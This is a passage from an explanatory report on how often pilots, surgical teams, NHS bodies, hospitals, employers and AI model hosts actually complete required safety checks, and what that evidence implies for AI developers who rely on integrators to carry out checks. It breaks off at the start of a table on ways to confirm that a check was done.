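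A handoff between companies is harder. Two doctors on a ward can look at the same patient and usually work for the same hospital, whereas Spirit's staff could not read Boeing's message log. A company may also have a commercial reason to describe unfinished work as finished, particularly if it gets paid on completion. Sometimes the sender never meets the receiver. Meta, for example, doesn't know who will download Llama 4, so no one repeats back its request for safety testing.

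An evaluation partner is in a better position because it deals directly with the developer and both know when a test is about to start. Asking the partner to restate whether the environment should be online or offline takes a minute, and might have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. But the I-PASS studies all took place inside hospitals, so the 23% reduction in errors is not a reliable estimate for handoffs between companies.

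Each additional company also adds another handoff. At Huntington, news of the skipped steps would have had to pass from the subcontractor's mechanic to Raytheon Aerospace, then to the airline, and then to the pilots before they could have acted on it. If the warning had a 90% chance of being passed on at each of those three handoffs, it would have had about a 73% chance of reaching the pilots.

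## How often trained people skip required checks

The pilots of a Gulfstream G-IV business jet that crashed at Bedford, Massachusetts, on 31 May 2014 had skipped a required test of the flight controls. The test was on one of the plane's checklists, to be done after starting the engines. It had not been lost in a handoff, since the pilots had flown the same plane for years, almost always with each other. A lock that protects the controls from wind on a parked plane was still on, so the jet could not lift off. It ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, and all seven people on board died.

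Measured rates of skipping required checks range from under 1% to 98%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted and how they counted it.

### One crew and 143,756 flights

According to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), data from a recorder on the Gulfstream showed that the pilots had not done a complete control check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs, though they may have done part of the check before some of them. The NTSB called the habit intentional, but both pilots had died, so it had little hard evidence about their reasons.

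In its manual, the company required pilots to complete every checklist and warned that they could lose their jobs for wilfully ignoring procedures. But the chief pilot, who had to enforce the manual, was one of the two pilots on the plane. The company did not monitor flight data. It passed a safety audit in 2012 based on annual simulator tests, and the auditors never watched the crew fly.

The NTSB could find no figures on how common such omissions were, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association to collect some. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. The researchers used flight data to determine whether pilots had moved every required control surface to its limit in both directions. Pilots had missed at least one surface before 17.66% of flights,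 with partial checks before 15.62% and no valid check of any surface before 2.03%. Under this strict definition, a pilot who moved every surface but always stopped short of the limit would count as having done no check.

The Bedford crew's 98% should be compared with the 17.66% average, because both figures count partial checks as noncompliance. NBAA gives no breakdown by crew. The average would be about the same if crews like Bedford's had flown 18% of the flights and every other crew had complied fully.

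The true rate across business aviation may be higher. Only about 1% of operators had a programme for monitoring flight data, and those that did were probably more careful than most.

Behaviour changed only a little after news of the crash. The share of flights with no check fell from an average of 2.80% before the crash to 1.47% afterwards. Part of this fall may have been unrelated to the crash, because an unusually bad January 2013 raised the earlier average. Partial checks did not become significantly rarer. The overall share of flights with a partial check or none was 17.66% up to the publication of the NTSB's final report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three months after it.

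Gulfstream had backed up the check with a mechanical interlock meant to keep pilots from applying much power with the controls locked, but on the planes investigators tested, the throttles could move three to four times as far as intended. The company and the regulator had approved the design from drawings, without a functional test. The NTSB suggested that if crews do routine checks much less often than people assume, designers may need to reconsider how much protection they expect from them.

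### Sixty flights from the cockpit jump seat

Flight data don't show whether a pilot read a checklist. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every departure from written procedures, however minor. There were 899, an average of 15 per flight, with a range of 1 to 38.

Crews rarely missed a checklist. On 13 occasions a pilot failed to call for one, but in 10 of these the other pilot suggested running it, which left three missed checklists in 60 flights. One of the airlines used ten checklists per flight, and if that was typical, crews missed about 1 in 200.

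The same crews far more often missed a call that one pilot must make when the plane is 1,000 feet from the altitude where it will level off. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed this call about a third of the time, often because they spoke only after an automatic chime had sounded. The chime gave the same reminder, but it would not have sounded if someone had set up the automation wrongly, which is one of the mistakes the call is meant to catch.

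One estimate puts departures across all procedures at probably well under 1% of opportunities. Berman, who observed the crews, couldn't reliably distinguish deliberate departures from mistakes, and he probably missed some events while taking notes. The crews knew he was there, so they may have followed procedures more carefully than usual.

The NTSB cites a much higher figure from observations of more than 20,000 airline flights. Crews intentionally departed from procedure at least once on 49% of them. This is compatible with a low rate per step. If a flight has 200 steps and the crew has an independent 1 in 300 chance of departing from each, about 49% of flights will include at least one departure.

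### Surgical checklists on video and on file

The World Health Organization introduced its surgical safety checklist in 2008. Staff confirm its 19 items aloud in three phases: a sign-in before anaesthesia, a time-out before the first incision, and a sign-out before the patient leaves the operating room. Many hospitals adapt the list. Staff usually also record which checks they have done, so researchers can compare the record with a video of the same operation.

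Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared records with video for 45 gynaecological operations in one room at a Copenhagen hospital, which used a 28-item version of the checklist. Staff completed 89% of the items according to the records, but only 47% on video. Every operation had a sign-in and a time-out, so a study that measured only whether those phases took place would have found perfect compliance. But the typical time-out lasted about 40 seconds and covered fewer than half of its eight items.

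The video count included an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse who silently checked for allergies got no credit. This is a fair test of whether staff used the checklist as designed, because the checklist is meant to share information with the whole team. But the count may understate how often someone knew the answer.

In 31 of the 45 operations, the nurse had ticked most of the sign-in list, including the same 12 of its 15 items each time. This looks more like a habit of ticking boxes than a record of what people said.

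A second hospital had almost the same gap. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) covers 212 procedures on blood vessels. Staff reported completing 95.5% of time-out items, but video showed that they completed an average of 46.8%. Each study covers one hospital and a narrow range of operations, so neither can give a rate for surgery in general.

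Compliance rates taken from written records can differ greatly depending on whether a study counts forms that are present or forms that are complete. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* found the form in the patient's chart in 93% of cases, but staff had ticked every item in only 22%. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, found that teams started the checklist more than 90% of the time, but the share they completed under observation varied widely. *Beyond compliance*, a newer review of 13 observational studies, assesses completeness as well as compliance.

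### Eight hospitals and a whole province

The surgical safety checklist spread quickly because of its early results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) collected data from eight hospitals around the world on 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

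These improvements came even though staff still skipped some steps. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics within an hour before the incision and counting the sponges at the end. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, so 43% still missed at least one. If the steps were independent and equally reliable, the final figure would mean staff did each one about 91% of the time. Researchers or their trained data collectors watched 37.5% of the operations, and the surgical teams supplied the data for the rest.

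In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared more than 100,000 procedures performed before 101 Ontario hospitals introduced checklists with a similar number performed afterwards. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Hospitals had to report publicly how often they used the checklist, and almost all the large community hospitals later reported 99% or 100% use.

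One explanation is that hospital staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted the hospitals' figures in an editorial on the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. The Copenhagen videos make his doubt more credible, since a team there could hold a time-out every time and still leave out half of it. But nobody filmed the operations in Ontario, so the explanation remains a guess.

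Ontario's patients also had fewer deaths and complications to prevent, because about 61% of procedures there were on patients who did not stay in hospital, compared with about 10% in Haynes and colleagues' eight-hospital study. At that study's high-income hospitals, complications fell significantly, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant either. Like the 2014 I-PASS study, the eight-hospital study had no comparison group, so the checklist may not have caused all of the improvement. A lack of training is less likely to explain Ontario's result, since 97 of its 101 hospitals ran a special programme to introduce the checklist.

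Other research has not settled the question. A study by van Klei and colleagues found fewer deaths only among patients whose checklists were completed. This could be because the checks save lives, but teams may also leave more checklists unfinished in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway. All three meta-analyses assessed in *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but the assessment rated confidence in their results as critically low. The evidence that records overstate compliance is more direct because it compares two accounts of the same operations.

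### Why the rates are so far apart

| Source and sample | Method | What counts as a miss | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB: one crew, 175 take-offs | Flight recorder | No complete control check | 98% |
| NBAA: 143,756 business flights | Flight recorders | At least one surface without a valid check | 17.66% |
| NBAA: the same flights | Flight recorders | No valid check of any surface | 2.03% |
| Dismukes and Berman: 60 airline flights | Observer in the cockpit | Altitude call late or missing | About 33% |
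| Dismukes and Berman: the same flights | Observer in the cockpit | Whole checklist missing | About 0.5% |
| Møller and colleagues: 45 operations | Video | Item not spoken at the right time | 53% |
| Møller and colleagues: the same operations | Hospital records | Item not ticked | 11% |
| Haynes and colleagues: 3,955 patients | Observers and surgical teams | At least one of six steps missing | 43% |
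| Urbach and colleagues: large Ontario hospitals | Hospitals' own reports | No checklist used | Mostly 0–1% |

When both rates use the same definition, the Bedford crew's was between five and six times the business aviation average. Comparing the crew's 98% with the 2.03% for business aviation makes it look 48 times as high, because only one of those figures includes partial checks.

The method made almost as much difference in Copenhagen, where the video revealed nearly five times as many missed items as the records did. This ratio can't correct self-reported figures elsewhere, because the gap depends on who fills in the form and what happens if they leave it blank. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues sent observers to ten hospitals for *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (2015), after a statewide survey contradicted the hospitals' claim to use checklists as standard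 practice.

How often trained people skip a check also depends on the check. The airline crews were equally well trained for the checklists and the altitude call, but missed one about 66 times as often as the other. A single compliance rate for "pilots" or "surgeons" would hide such differences.

### Why people skip checks

Experienced people forget steps in tasks they know well. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes found memory failures in about 6% of 1,299 incident reports, and attributed them to the way memory works in routine tasks rather than to a lack of expertise. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) reports 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

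The psychologist James Reason argued that people are especially likely to omit steps near the end of a task, when their minds have moved on to the next one. Evidence from surgery partly supports this. The Copenhagen teams skipped the sign-out entirely in nine of the 45 operations, more often than they skipped the sign-in or the time-out, and the review of 26 studies found that teams did the sign-out less than half the time. But when the Copenhagen teams did hold a sign-out, they covered 57% of its items, a larger share than in either earlier phase. The lack of a cue may explain the omissions just as well as the sign-out's place at the end, because the sign-in comes before anaesthesia and the time-out before the incision, but no particular event prompts the sign-out.

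Some of the pilots Berman observed put off a checklist item and later forgot it, and others lost their place when interrupted. In many cases, though, pilots omitted an item with no visible interruption. Pilots who have set a switch correctly on hundreds of flights may remember setting it on an earlier flight instead of the current one, or look at a wrong setting and see the right one. NASA's eye-tracking studies, described in a Flight Safety Foundation article, also found that people tend to see what they expect.

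The evidence that time pressure leads trained people to skip checks is weaker than one might expect. An earlier NTSB study had linked late flights to accidents caused by crew error, but Dismukes and Berman found no significant increase in deviations from procedure on the 15 late flights in their sample. With so few late flights, they could have missed a modest effect, and crews that left on time may have hurried to do so. Staff in the gynaecology study included the checklist less often at night, but tiredness, thinner staffing or more urgent cases could explain this as well as time pressure.

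**Procedures that don't fit the work.** At the observed airlines, pilots usually had to set up the cockpit from memory and then use a checklist to confirm the most important items. The most common checklist deviation, with 48 cases, was to skip the setup from memory and work only from the list. One airline's list repeated nearly all of the setup, so doing both may have seemed pointless. Another checklist required pilots to stop partway through and wait for the right moment to tell the flight attendants to sit down. The airline rewrote that checklist during the study.

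**Gradual acceptance.** People who skip a check without harm may come to see skipping it as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Before the disaster, managers and engineers had grown used to damaged rocket seals because earlier flights had returned safely. The NTSB thought something similar had probably happened at Bedford.

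Pilots seldom get feedback that would stop this drift. In a sample of 31 of the observed flights, 89% of deviations from procedure had no discernible effect beyond weakening a safeguard, and across all 60 flights someone corrected only 18% of deviations. Captains were more than twice as likely to correct a first officer who was flying as first officers were to correct a captain who was flying. In surgery, Rennie and colleagues found that more experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out. This is consistent with drift, but it could also reflect their seniority or the kinds of operations they did.

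The NTSB suggested that large airlines resist drift partly because their pilots often fly with new colleagues. But crews on their first day together departed from procedure more often, 18.6 times per flight compared with 13.9 for other crews. Most of the extra departures were in operating the plane, and the increase in checklist deviations was not statistically significant. Mixing crews could therefore still help prevent the kind of habit that formed at Bedford.

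### Departures that keep work safe

Some departures from procedure are sensible. If air traffic control radios a crew just as a pilot should announce 1,000 feet to go, the pilot is right to listen to the message first. For this reason, Dismukes and Berman avoided the word "error." They argue that when pilots miss a call a third of the time, telling them to try harder is unlikely to help, and the airline should consider changing the procedure.

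A written procedure can also be wrong in ways that only the people using it can see. The people who wrote it may have assumed that a pilot would be free at a time when that pilot is busy. One airline, for example, made one person enter all the data into the flight computer during the descent. If crews had followed every such procedure exactly, they might have paid less attention to flying.

But a harmful departure can seem just as reasonable. Suppose a crew leaves the control lock on once in 10,000 flights. Pilots who skip the control check 175 times have about a 98% chance of never needing it, so the check will seem like a waste of time. They can't tell from their own record whether the check is useless or the fault it catches is rare.

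Landings show how hard it is to leave such decisions to people on the spot. Airlines require pilots to abandon an approach if the plane is not stable (at the right speed and on the right path) by a set height. On eight of the 60 observed flights, the crew continued an unstable approach below that height. All eight planes became stable before landing, so each crew could claim sound judgement, but one became stable only 200 feet above the ground and landed too far along the runway. Dismukes and Berman recommend that airlines either enforce such a limit without exception or state openly how much discretion pilots have. If managers announce a strict rule but reward punctuality, pilots may conclude that none of the rules are serious.

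An AI developer that specifies checks from a distance is likely to get some of them wrong. Suppose the shop's bank treats duplicate refund requests as fraud and would freeze the account if the software firm ran the laboratory's refund test. The payment engineer could reasonably run the test on a copy of the payment system. But if the engineer reports only "passed", the laboratory won't know that its instructions need changing. It also won't know that the test ran on a copy, which makes the result worthless if the copy has a limit that the real system lacks.

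Developers can more easily tell whether a departure from a check is useful or careless if they explain what hazard the check is for and which parts integrators may adapt. They can also ask integrators to propose any other change before the test, with a reason. If several integrators object to the same step, the developer should first consider whether the step is at fault. An airline can send an observer to find a badly designed checklist, but a developer that never sees its integrators at work depends on them to report the problem.

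Improvising is easiest to justify when stopping would be dangerous, as it often is during a flight or surgery. An engineer who can't complete a network check before an evaluation can leave the models switched off and call the developer, and a shop can open its refund assistant a day later. These delays cost money but put nobody at risk, so the engineer and the shop have little reason to change or skip a check without asking. A doctor reviewing machine-written advice for a patient who needs treatment now may not have time to ask, so the developer has to decide in advance what the doctor may do when the normal review isn't possible.

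## What AI integrators and deployers have done with required checks

Most studies of AI integrators and deployers rely on document counts or the organisations' own accounts, rather than direct observation, which researchers have used with pilots and surgeons. None of these AI studies measures how often integrators carry out a safety check specified by a leading AI developer. The nearest evidence comes from hospitals and hiring, where laws require some checks on software, and from a Chinese developer's tests of the companies that host its models.

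### Safety cases in England's health service

England's National Health Service (NHS) divides the safety assessment of a digital tool between its manufacturer and the organisation that uses it. A standard called DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to identify and reduce the clinical risks in its product. DCB0160 requires each hospital trust or other NHS body to do the same for its own setting. Each assessment produces a written safety case. A manufacturer can reuse its safety case for every customer, but each deployer needs its own. Both standards have legal force, and an NHS body may not buy a tool without the manufacturer's assessment or put it into use without completing its own.

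For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS bodies in early 2025. 204 bodies replied, and 178 gave the number of tools they used. The total was 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each body that used it.

| Safety cases on file | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and deployer's | 17.3% |
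| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Deployer's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some bodies didn't answer every question, so each share is calculated from a different number of deployments, between about 8,500 and 9,300. The study's estimate that more than 10,000 tools have no safety case assumes that the remaining deployments are similar.

The two assessments tend to go together. NHS bodies had their own safety case for about two-thirds of the tools for which they had the manufacturer's, but for only about 6% of the tools for which they didn't. Both figures are rough because they combine shares with different denominators. A deployer may find its own assessment much harder if the manufacturer hasn't explained which risks remain. But a well-run trust would also be more likely to have both documents, so the figures can't show that supplying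 the manufacturer's safety case would lead deployers to produce their own.

The average NHS body had both safety cases for 34.7% of its tools, twice the rate for all tools combined, so bodies with more tools tended to have assessed a smaller share of them. Thirteen bodies reported full compliance, and the largest of these had 50 tools.

Someone may have assessed a tool even if its safety case is missing. One NHS body replied that suppliers should provide the manufacturer's document by default, but that it didn't record whether they had. Others had put off the work. One had started its clinical safety process only in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. Another reviewed older systems after a serious incident or when they were being changed.

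Some bodies took a narrow view of which tools the standards cover. One counted only its "five core" record systems, and three hospital trusts reported using just three digital tools each. A trust that leaves out most of its software can report a high compliance rate, so the true rate across the NHS may be lower than 17.3%.

A complete set of documents does not guarantee a good assessment. Oskrochi and colleagues did not judge the quality of the safety cases, but they know of some that were barely edited templates or were taken from another organisation without changes for local conditions. The clinicians who carry out the assessments typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training. Two of the four researchers sell clinical safety services, so they have an interest in making the problem look serious, but the counts came from the NHS bodies.

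The study gives no separate figure for AI, and much of the software it covers is probably conventional. It does show that even when deployers have a legal duty to check their tools, most tools can lack evidence of a check if nobody asks for it. According to BMJ Group, the researchers have since written that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance.

### Local tests in American hospitals

A predictive model is trained on data from past patients, often at other hospitals, and may be less accurate for patients who differ from them. A hospital can check this by comparing the model's predictions with its own patients' outcomes. Nong and colleagues found in *Health Affairs* that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested their models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested for bias. The figures come from the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey,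 according to MedTech Dive, which notes that predictive models don't always involve AI.

Some uses of the models had direct consequences for patients. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that 92% of hospitals with models used them to predict how inpatients would fare, and 79% used them to identify high-risk outpatients.

Most of these hospitals (79%) used models from the company that supplied their electronic record system. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* notes that local testing was more common at hospitals that had built their own models than at those using a vendor's. Hospitals that buy models have more reason to test them, because they know less about how the models work. The difference may be due to money and staff, since hospitals with higher profit margins were also more likely to test, and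 a hospital able to build a model already has people who can test one.

Nong and colleagues want more hospitals to test locally, but the 61% and 44% don't measure how often hospitals skipped required checks. The figures don't distinguish hospitals whose supplier or regulator had asked for a test from those that nobody had asked. Some of the 39% that didn't test for accuracy may have skipped a requirement, while others were never assigned the test. The hospitals also reported their own testing, and a "yes" in the survey doesn't indicate how thorough the test was.

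The American figure of 61% is a share of hospitals, while the English figure of 17.3% is a share of tools, so the two don't show that American hospitals are more diligent. Of the 147 NHS bodies that provided enough data to calculate a rate, 131 (89%) had both safety cases for at least one tool, although in the same data only 17.3% of tools had undergone all the required safety work.

### Bias audits in New York City

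In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and sex bias. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Employers usually rent these tools from vendors, many of them outside the city's jurisdiction, so the city put the duty on the employer. Typically, neither the employer nor its auditor can see the tool's inner workings or training data.

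The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

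For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in total. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report, and this software often includes automated screening.

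The 5% can't be read as a compliance rate because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers the law covers. The law applies only if the tool largely decides the outcome, for instance by counting for more than any other criterion, and employers judge this for themselves. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them need an audit. An employer might also have posted an audit somewhere the students didn't find. Counting only the audits they found, the compliance rate would be 5% if the law covered all 391 employers and 100% if it covered only the 18 that posted audits.

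*Null Compliance* uses its title as the name for this situation, in which an investigator can find neither compliance nor a breach. It also points out that employers have reasons to stay silent. The maximum fine for a full year is $547,500, while an audit that reveals bias could help rejected applicants or federal regulators bring a much more expensive case.

Nearly all the audits that employers published in *Null Compliance*'s sample reported ratios above 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing information about applicants could often hide a worse result. In the earlier example, if 20 more women had applied without giving their sex and the tool had rejected them all, the women's actual selection rate would be 33% instead of the reported 40%, and the actual ratio would be 0.67.

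In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same 32 audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had not used its formal review workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

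One company may account for several of the 17 problems, so fewer than 17 of the 32 companies may have broken the law. These companies are also a poor sample of employers. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified companies with published audits, so employers that had posted no audit were left out.

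The city agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and 75% of state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations but declined to commit to a full investigation of the potential violations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the agency is now increasing enforcement under a new commissioner, including of AI-driven decisions, so a new search might find more audits.

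### Companies that host Moonshot's models

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and other companies host them and sell access. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot AI wrote that its Kimi K2 model performed inconsistently from one host to another and that customers had no easy way to check. It therefore published a test that anyone can run on a host's version of the model, along with results from its own service for comparison.

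Much of the test concerns tool calls, the structured messages a model sends to make other software do something, such as issue a refund. The software can't use a message that is formatted incorrectly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the test with vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. On Moonshot's own service, the model made 1,286 tool calls in response to 4,000 requests, and every call was valid. On the engineer's first run with vLLM, only 218 calls were valid.

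The engineer traced the failures to three mismatches between vLLM and Moonshot's files. As a security measure, vLLM passed on only the settings that a model's files declared. Moonshot's files did not declare the setting that signals the start of the model's turn, so vLLM dropped it without a warning. vLLM also converted empty messages into a form that Moonshot's template couldn't handle, which put stray text into the prompt. Finally, vLLM discarded calls whose IDs were not in the expected format. Moonshot's service corrects such IDs in the conversation history before they reach the model, but vLLM did not.

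The developer and the maker of the hosting software had each made reasonable choices that did not work together, and nobody had skipped an instruction. After Moonshot repaired its template, the engineer counted 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325, or 76%.

In some of the remaining failures, the model called a tool that the current request didn't list. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked. This could matter for safety if, for example, the furniture shop withdrew the refund tool halfway through a conversation. The assistant might still try to call it, and the software firm's own code would need to block the call.

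Moonshot AI has since expanded the test. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that the company tried various hosts and found widespread differences from its own service. Many of the strange scores users had reported came from using the wrong settings, so Moonshot made its own service enforce the right ones. The new version of the test first confirms that a host enforces them too. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, which is substantial but manageable for a hosting company.

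Of these cases, this is the closest to a delegated check by an AI developer. Moonshot specifies what correct operation means, and the host or someone else can test for it. But the announcement doesn't report how many hosts run the test or pass it, and "widespread" could mean many small differences or a few large ones. The test covers accuracy and correct operation, but none of its six parts tests whether the hosted model still refuses dangerous requests, so a host could pass all six with a model that had lost its safety training.

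### The FoloToy bear

FoloToy, a Singapore-based toymaker, sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma that used an OpenAI model. Researchers from the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, found that the bear would explain where to find matches and how to light them, and discuss sex in detail. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the company suspended FoloToy in November 2025 for violating its policies (Michigan Public, 2025).

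OpenAI told Fox Business that its rules apply to every company using its models through the API and that it monitors and enforces them, but the suspension came after PIRG's report. In its statements, OpenAI didn't say whether its monitoring had detected anything earlier.

OpenAI cited its ban on using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. It did not accuse FoloToy of skipping a required test, though a toymaker would be wise to test for such violations before selling a bear. FoloToy may have tested the bear and missed the problem. Some of PIRG's conversations lasted up to an hour, longer than many testers would spend, but AFP reported that the bear went into detail immediately when researchers brought up sexual "kink".

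AFP also reported, citing FoloToy's website, that the bear later ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI could withdraw its model but could not take the toy off the market. FoloToy would have learned little about the new model from any tests it had done with the old one.

### Licence plate alerts in Roseville

Flock Safety makes cameras that read licence plates and alert police when a plate matches a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. The police department in Roseville, California, requires officers to verify an alert before acting on it. Without this check, a misread plate could lead officers to stop an innocent driver as a suspected car thief.

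Roseville police analysed 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 and found that Flock cameras had misread the plate in 71% of them. Business Insider obtained the records, and Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026) summarises its investigation. The department said it knew of no wrongful stops or arrests from these alerts.

The 71% measures the cameras' errors, not the officers', and it could be that high even if the cameras rarely misread plates. Suppose that of every million passing cars, 100 are on the list and the cameras recognise them all, but the cameras also misread the plates of 250 unlisted cars as listed ones. About 71% of the alerts would then be wrong, although the cameras made this kind of error for only 1 car in 4,000.

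Flock says its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions. At 96%, about one in four seven-character plates would still contain a mistake, if errors were independent. Roseville's cameras did not operate in optimal conditions. They photographed only the backs of cars, to protect drivers' privacy, and Flock said they were older models mounted higher and farther away than it usually recommends. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* points out that Flock is responsible for installing and maintaining its own equipment.

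Forrester's *Rules Of The Road* presents Roseville as a city that failed to enforce its verification rule. Its main evidence is a police dispatch supervisor's remark, "we have it memorized", about one man's plate, which Flock's cameras had misread at least six times. But staff recognised the error because they had checked that plate before, and officials had tried to fix the problem by getting the owner to remove a plate cover. Sims, in *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong*, credits the verification rule with preventing stops on false alerts. Memorising the plate is still a weakness because, as Jalopnik notes, staff might ignore the alert if the car were really stolen.

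The rule appears to have worked, though nobody has published how often officers followed it. Many of the cars may have driven away before an officer could stop them, so no check would have been needed. If officers did check consistently, the high error rate may have helped, because they would have found a fault most of the time, unlike pilots testing their flight controls.

Verification can also fail if it covers only one kind of error. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, stopped Joel Feder, a motoring journalist, in a borrowed Range Rover after a Flock camera flagged its plate, "34 10 DTM", as stolen. Police in California had reported a plate stolen, but someone had entered it in the national database with characters missing, as "34 DTM", according to CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen, lead to police stop* (2026). Confirming that the plate was in the database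 would only have turned up the same faulty entry, though an officer who compared the car with the alert might have noticed the small "10". Flock said that an alert should be one part of an investigation, not the sole basis for a stop.

Sims reports that an internal Los Angeles police audit counted 161 innocent people pulled over in two months. Outdated or inaccurate data from other jurisdictions was a primary cause. Without the number of alerts or stops, this count can't be turned into a rate or compared with Roseville's.

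### What the figures can support

| Evidence | Who set the requirement | Who had to meet it | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskrochi and colleagues | National standards with legal force | Manufacturers and NHS bodies | Safety cases on file | Both present for 17.3% of deployments |
| Nong and colleagues | Unclear | US hospitals | Survey answers | 61% tested accuracy, 44% bias |
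| *Null Compliance* | New York City | Employers, using independent auditors | Audits found online | 18 of 391 employers |
| DLA Piper on the state audit | New York City | Employers, using independent auditors | Potential breaches in 32 published audits | City found 1, state at least 17 |
| vLLM | Moonshot AI | Anyone hosting the model | Valid tool calls in one engineer's tests | 218 at first, 1,007 after repairs |
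| FoloToy | OpenAI | FoloToy | One product's replies | A breach of policy; no data on checks |
| Roseville | The police department | Its officers | Misread plates in 1,427 alerts | 71% misread; no data on completed checks |

Among those setting the requirements, only Moonshot and OpenAI develop general-purpose AI models. Moonshot published a test of correct operation, and OpenAI enforced a ban on certain content. Neither case provides a completion rate for checks like the human review that OpenAI and Anthropic require, or the application testing that Meta requests. Chae and colleagues' survey of model cards doesn't provide one either, since it examined what developers publish and not what integrators do. The survey did find that a model's popularity is almost unrelated to how fully its card covers safety, so integrators of widely used models can't assume they will get better instructions.

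It is hard to tell whether the documents overstate or understate compliance. Staff in the Copenhagen operating room recorded checks that they had not done as specified. Some NHS bodies may have done assessments, or received them from manufacturers, without keeping a record. Both errors could occur among AI integrators, so a developer can't tell whether the 17.3% and 61% figures are too high or too low.

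These incidents don't show how reliably integrators carry out required checks. The cases involving FoloToy, Irregular's test environment and Anthropic's missing classifiers became news because something went wrong. Toymakers that tested their products well, or tested nothing but were luckier, did not get the same attention. PIRG examined four toys, which is too few to estimate how common the problem was, even if it had picked them at random.

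The NHS and New York evidence suggests that deployers can fail at an earlier stage than pilots and surgeons, when they decide whether a check applies to them. The Bedford pilots had a checklist that clearly applied to their plane. Some NHS bodies didn't think the standards covered most of their software, and New York employers could decide that the law didn't apply to their tools. An integrator may likewise read Anthropic's rule on medical recommendations and conclude that it doesn't cover the integrator's symptom checker because the tool only gives general information.

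A developer that sells access to its model could measure compliance better than the students in New York, because it knows who its customers are. It could pick a random sample of customers, determine which of their products fall under the review requirement, and ask those customers for evidence of recent reviews. The resulting compliance rate would also count customers who wrongly believe they are exempt. The developer of a downloadable model has no complete customer list to sample from.

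## Confirming that a check was done

A developer that asks a sample of customers for evidence of their reviews has to decide what evidence to accept. A signed statement takes almost no effort to provide, but people can sign for checks that nobody did. Other forms of evidence take more effort, and none rules out every kind of omission.

| Method | What a good result shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
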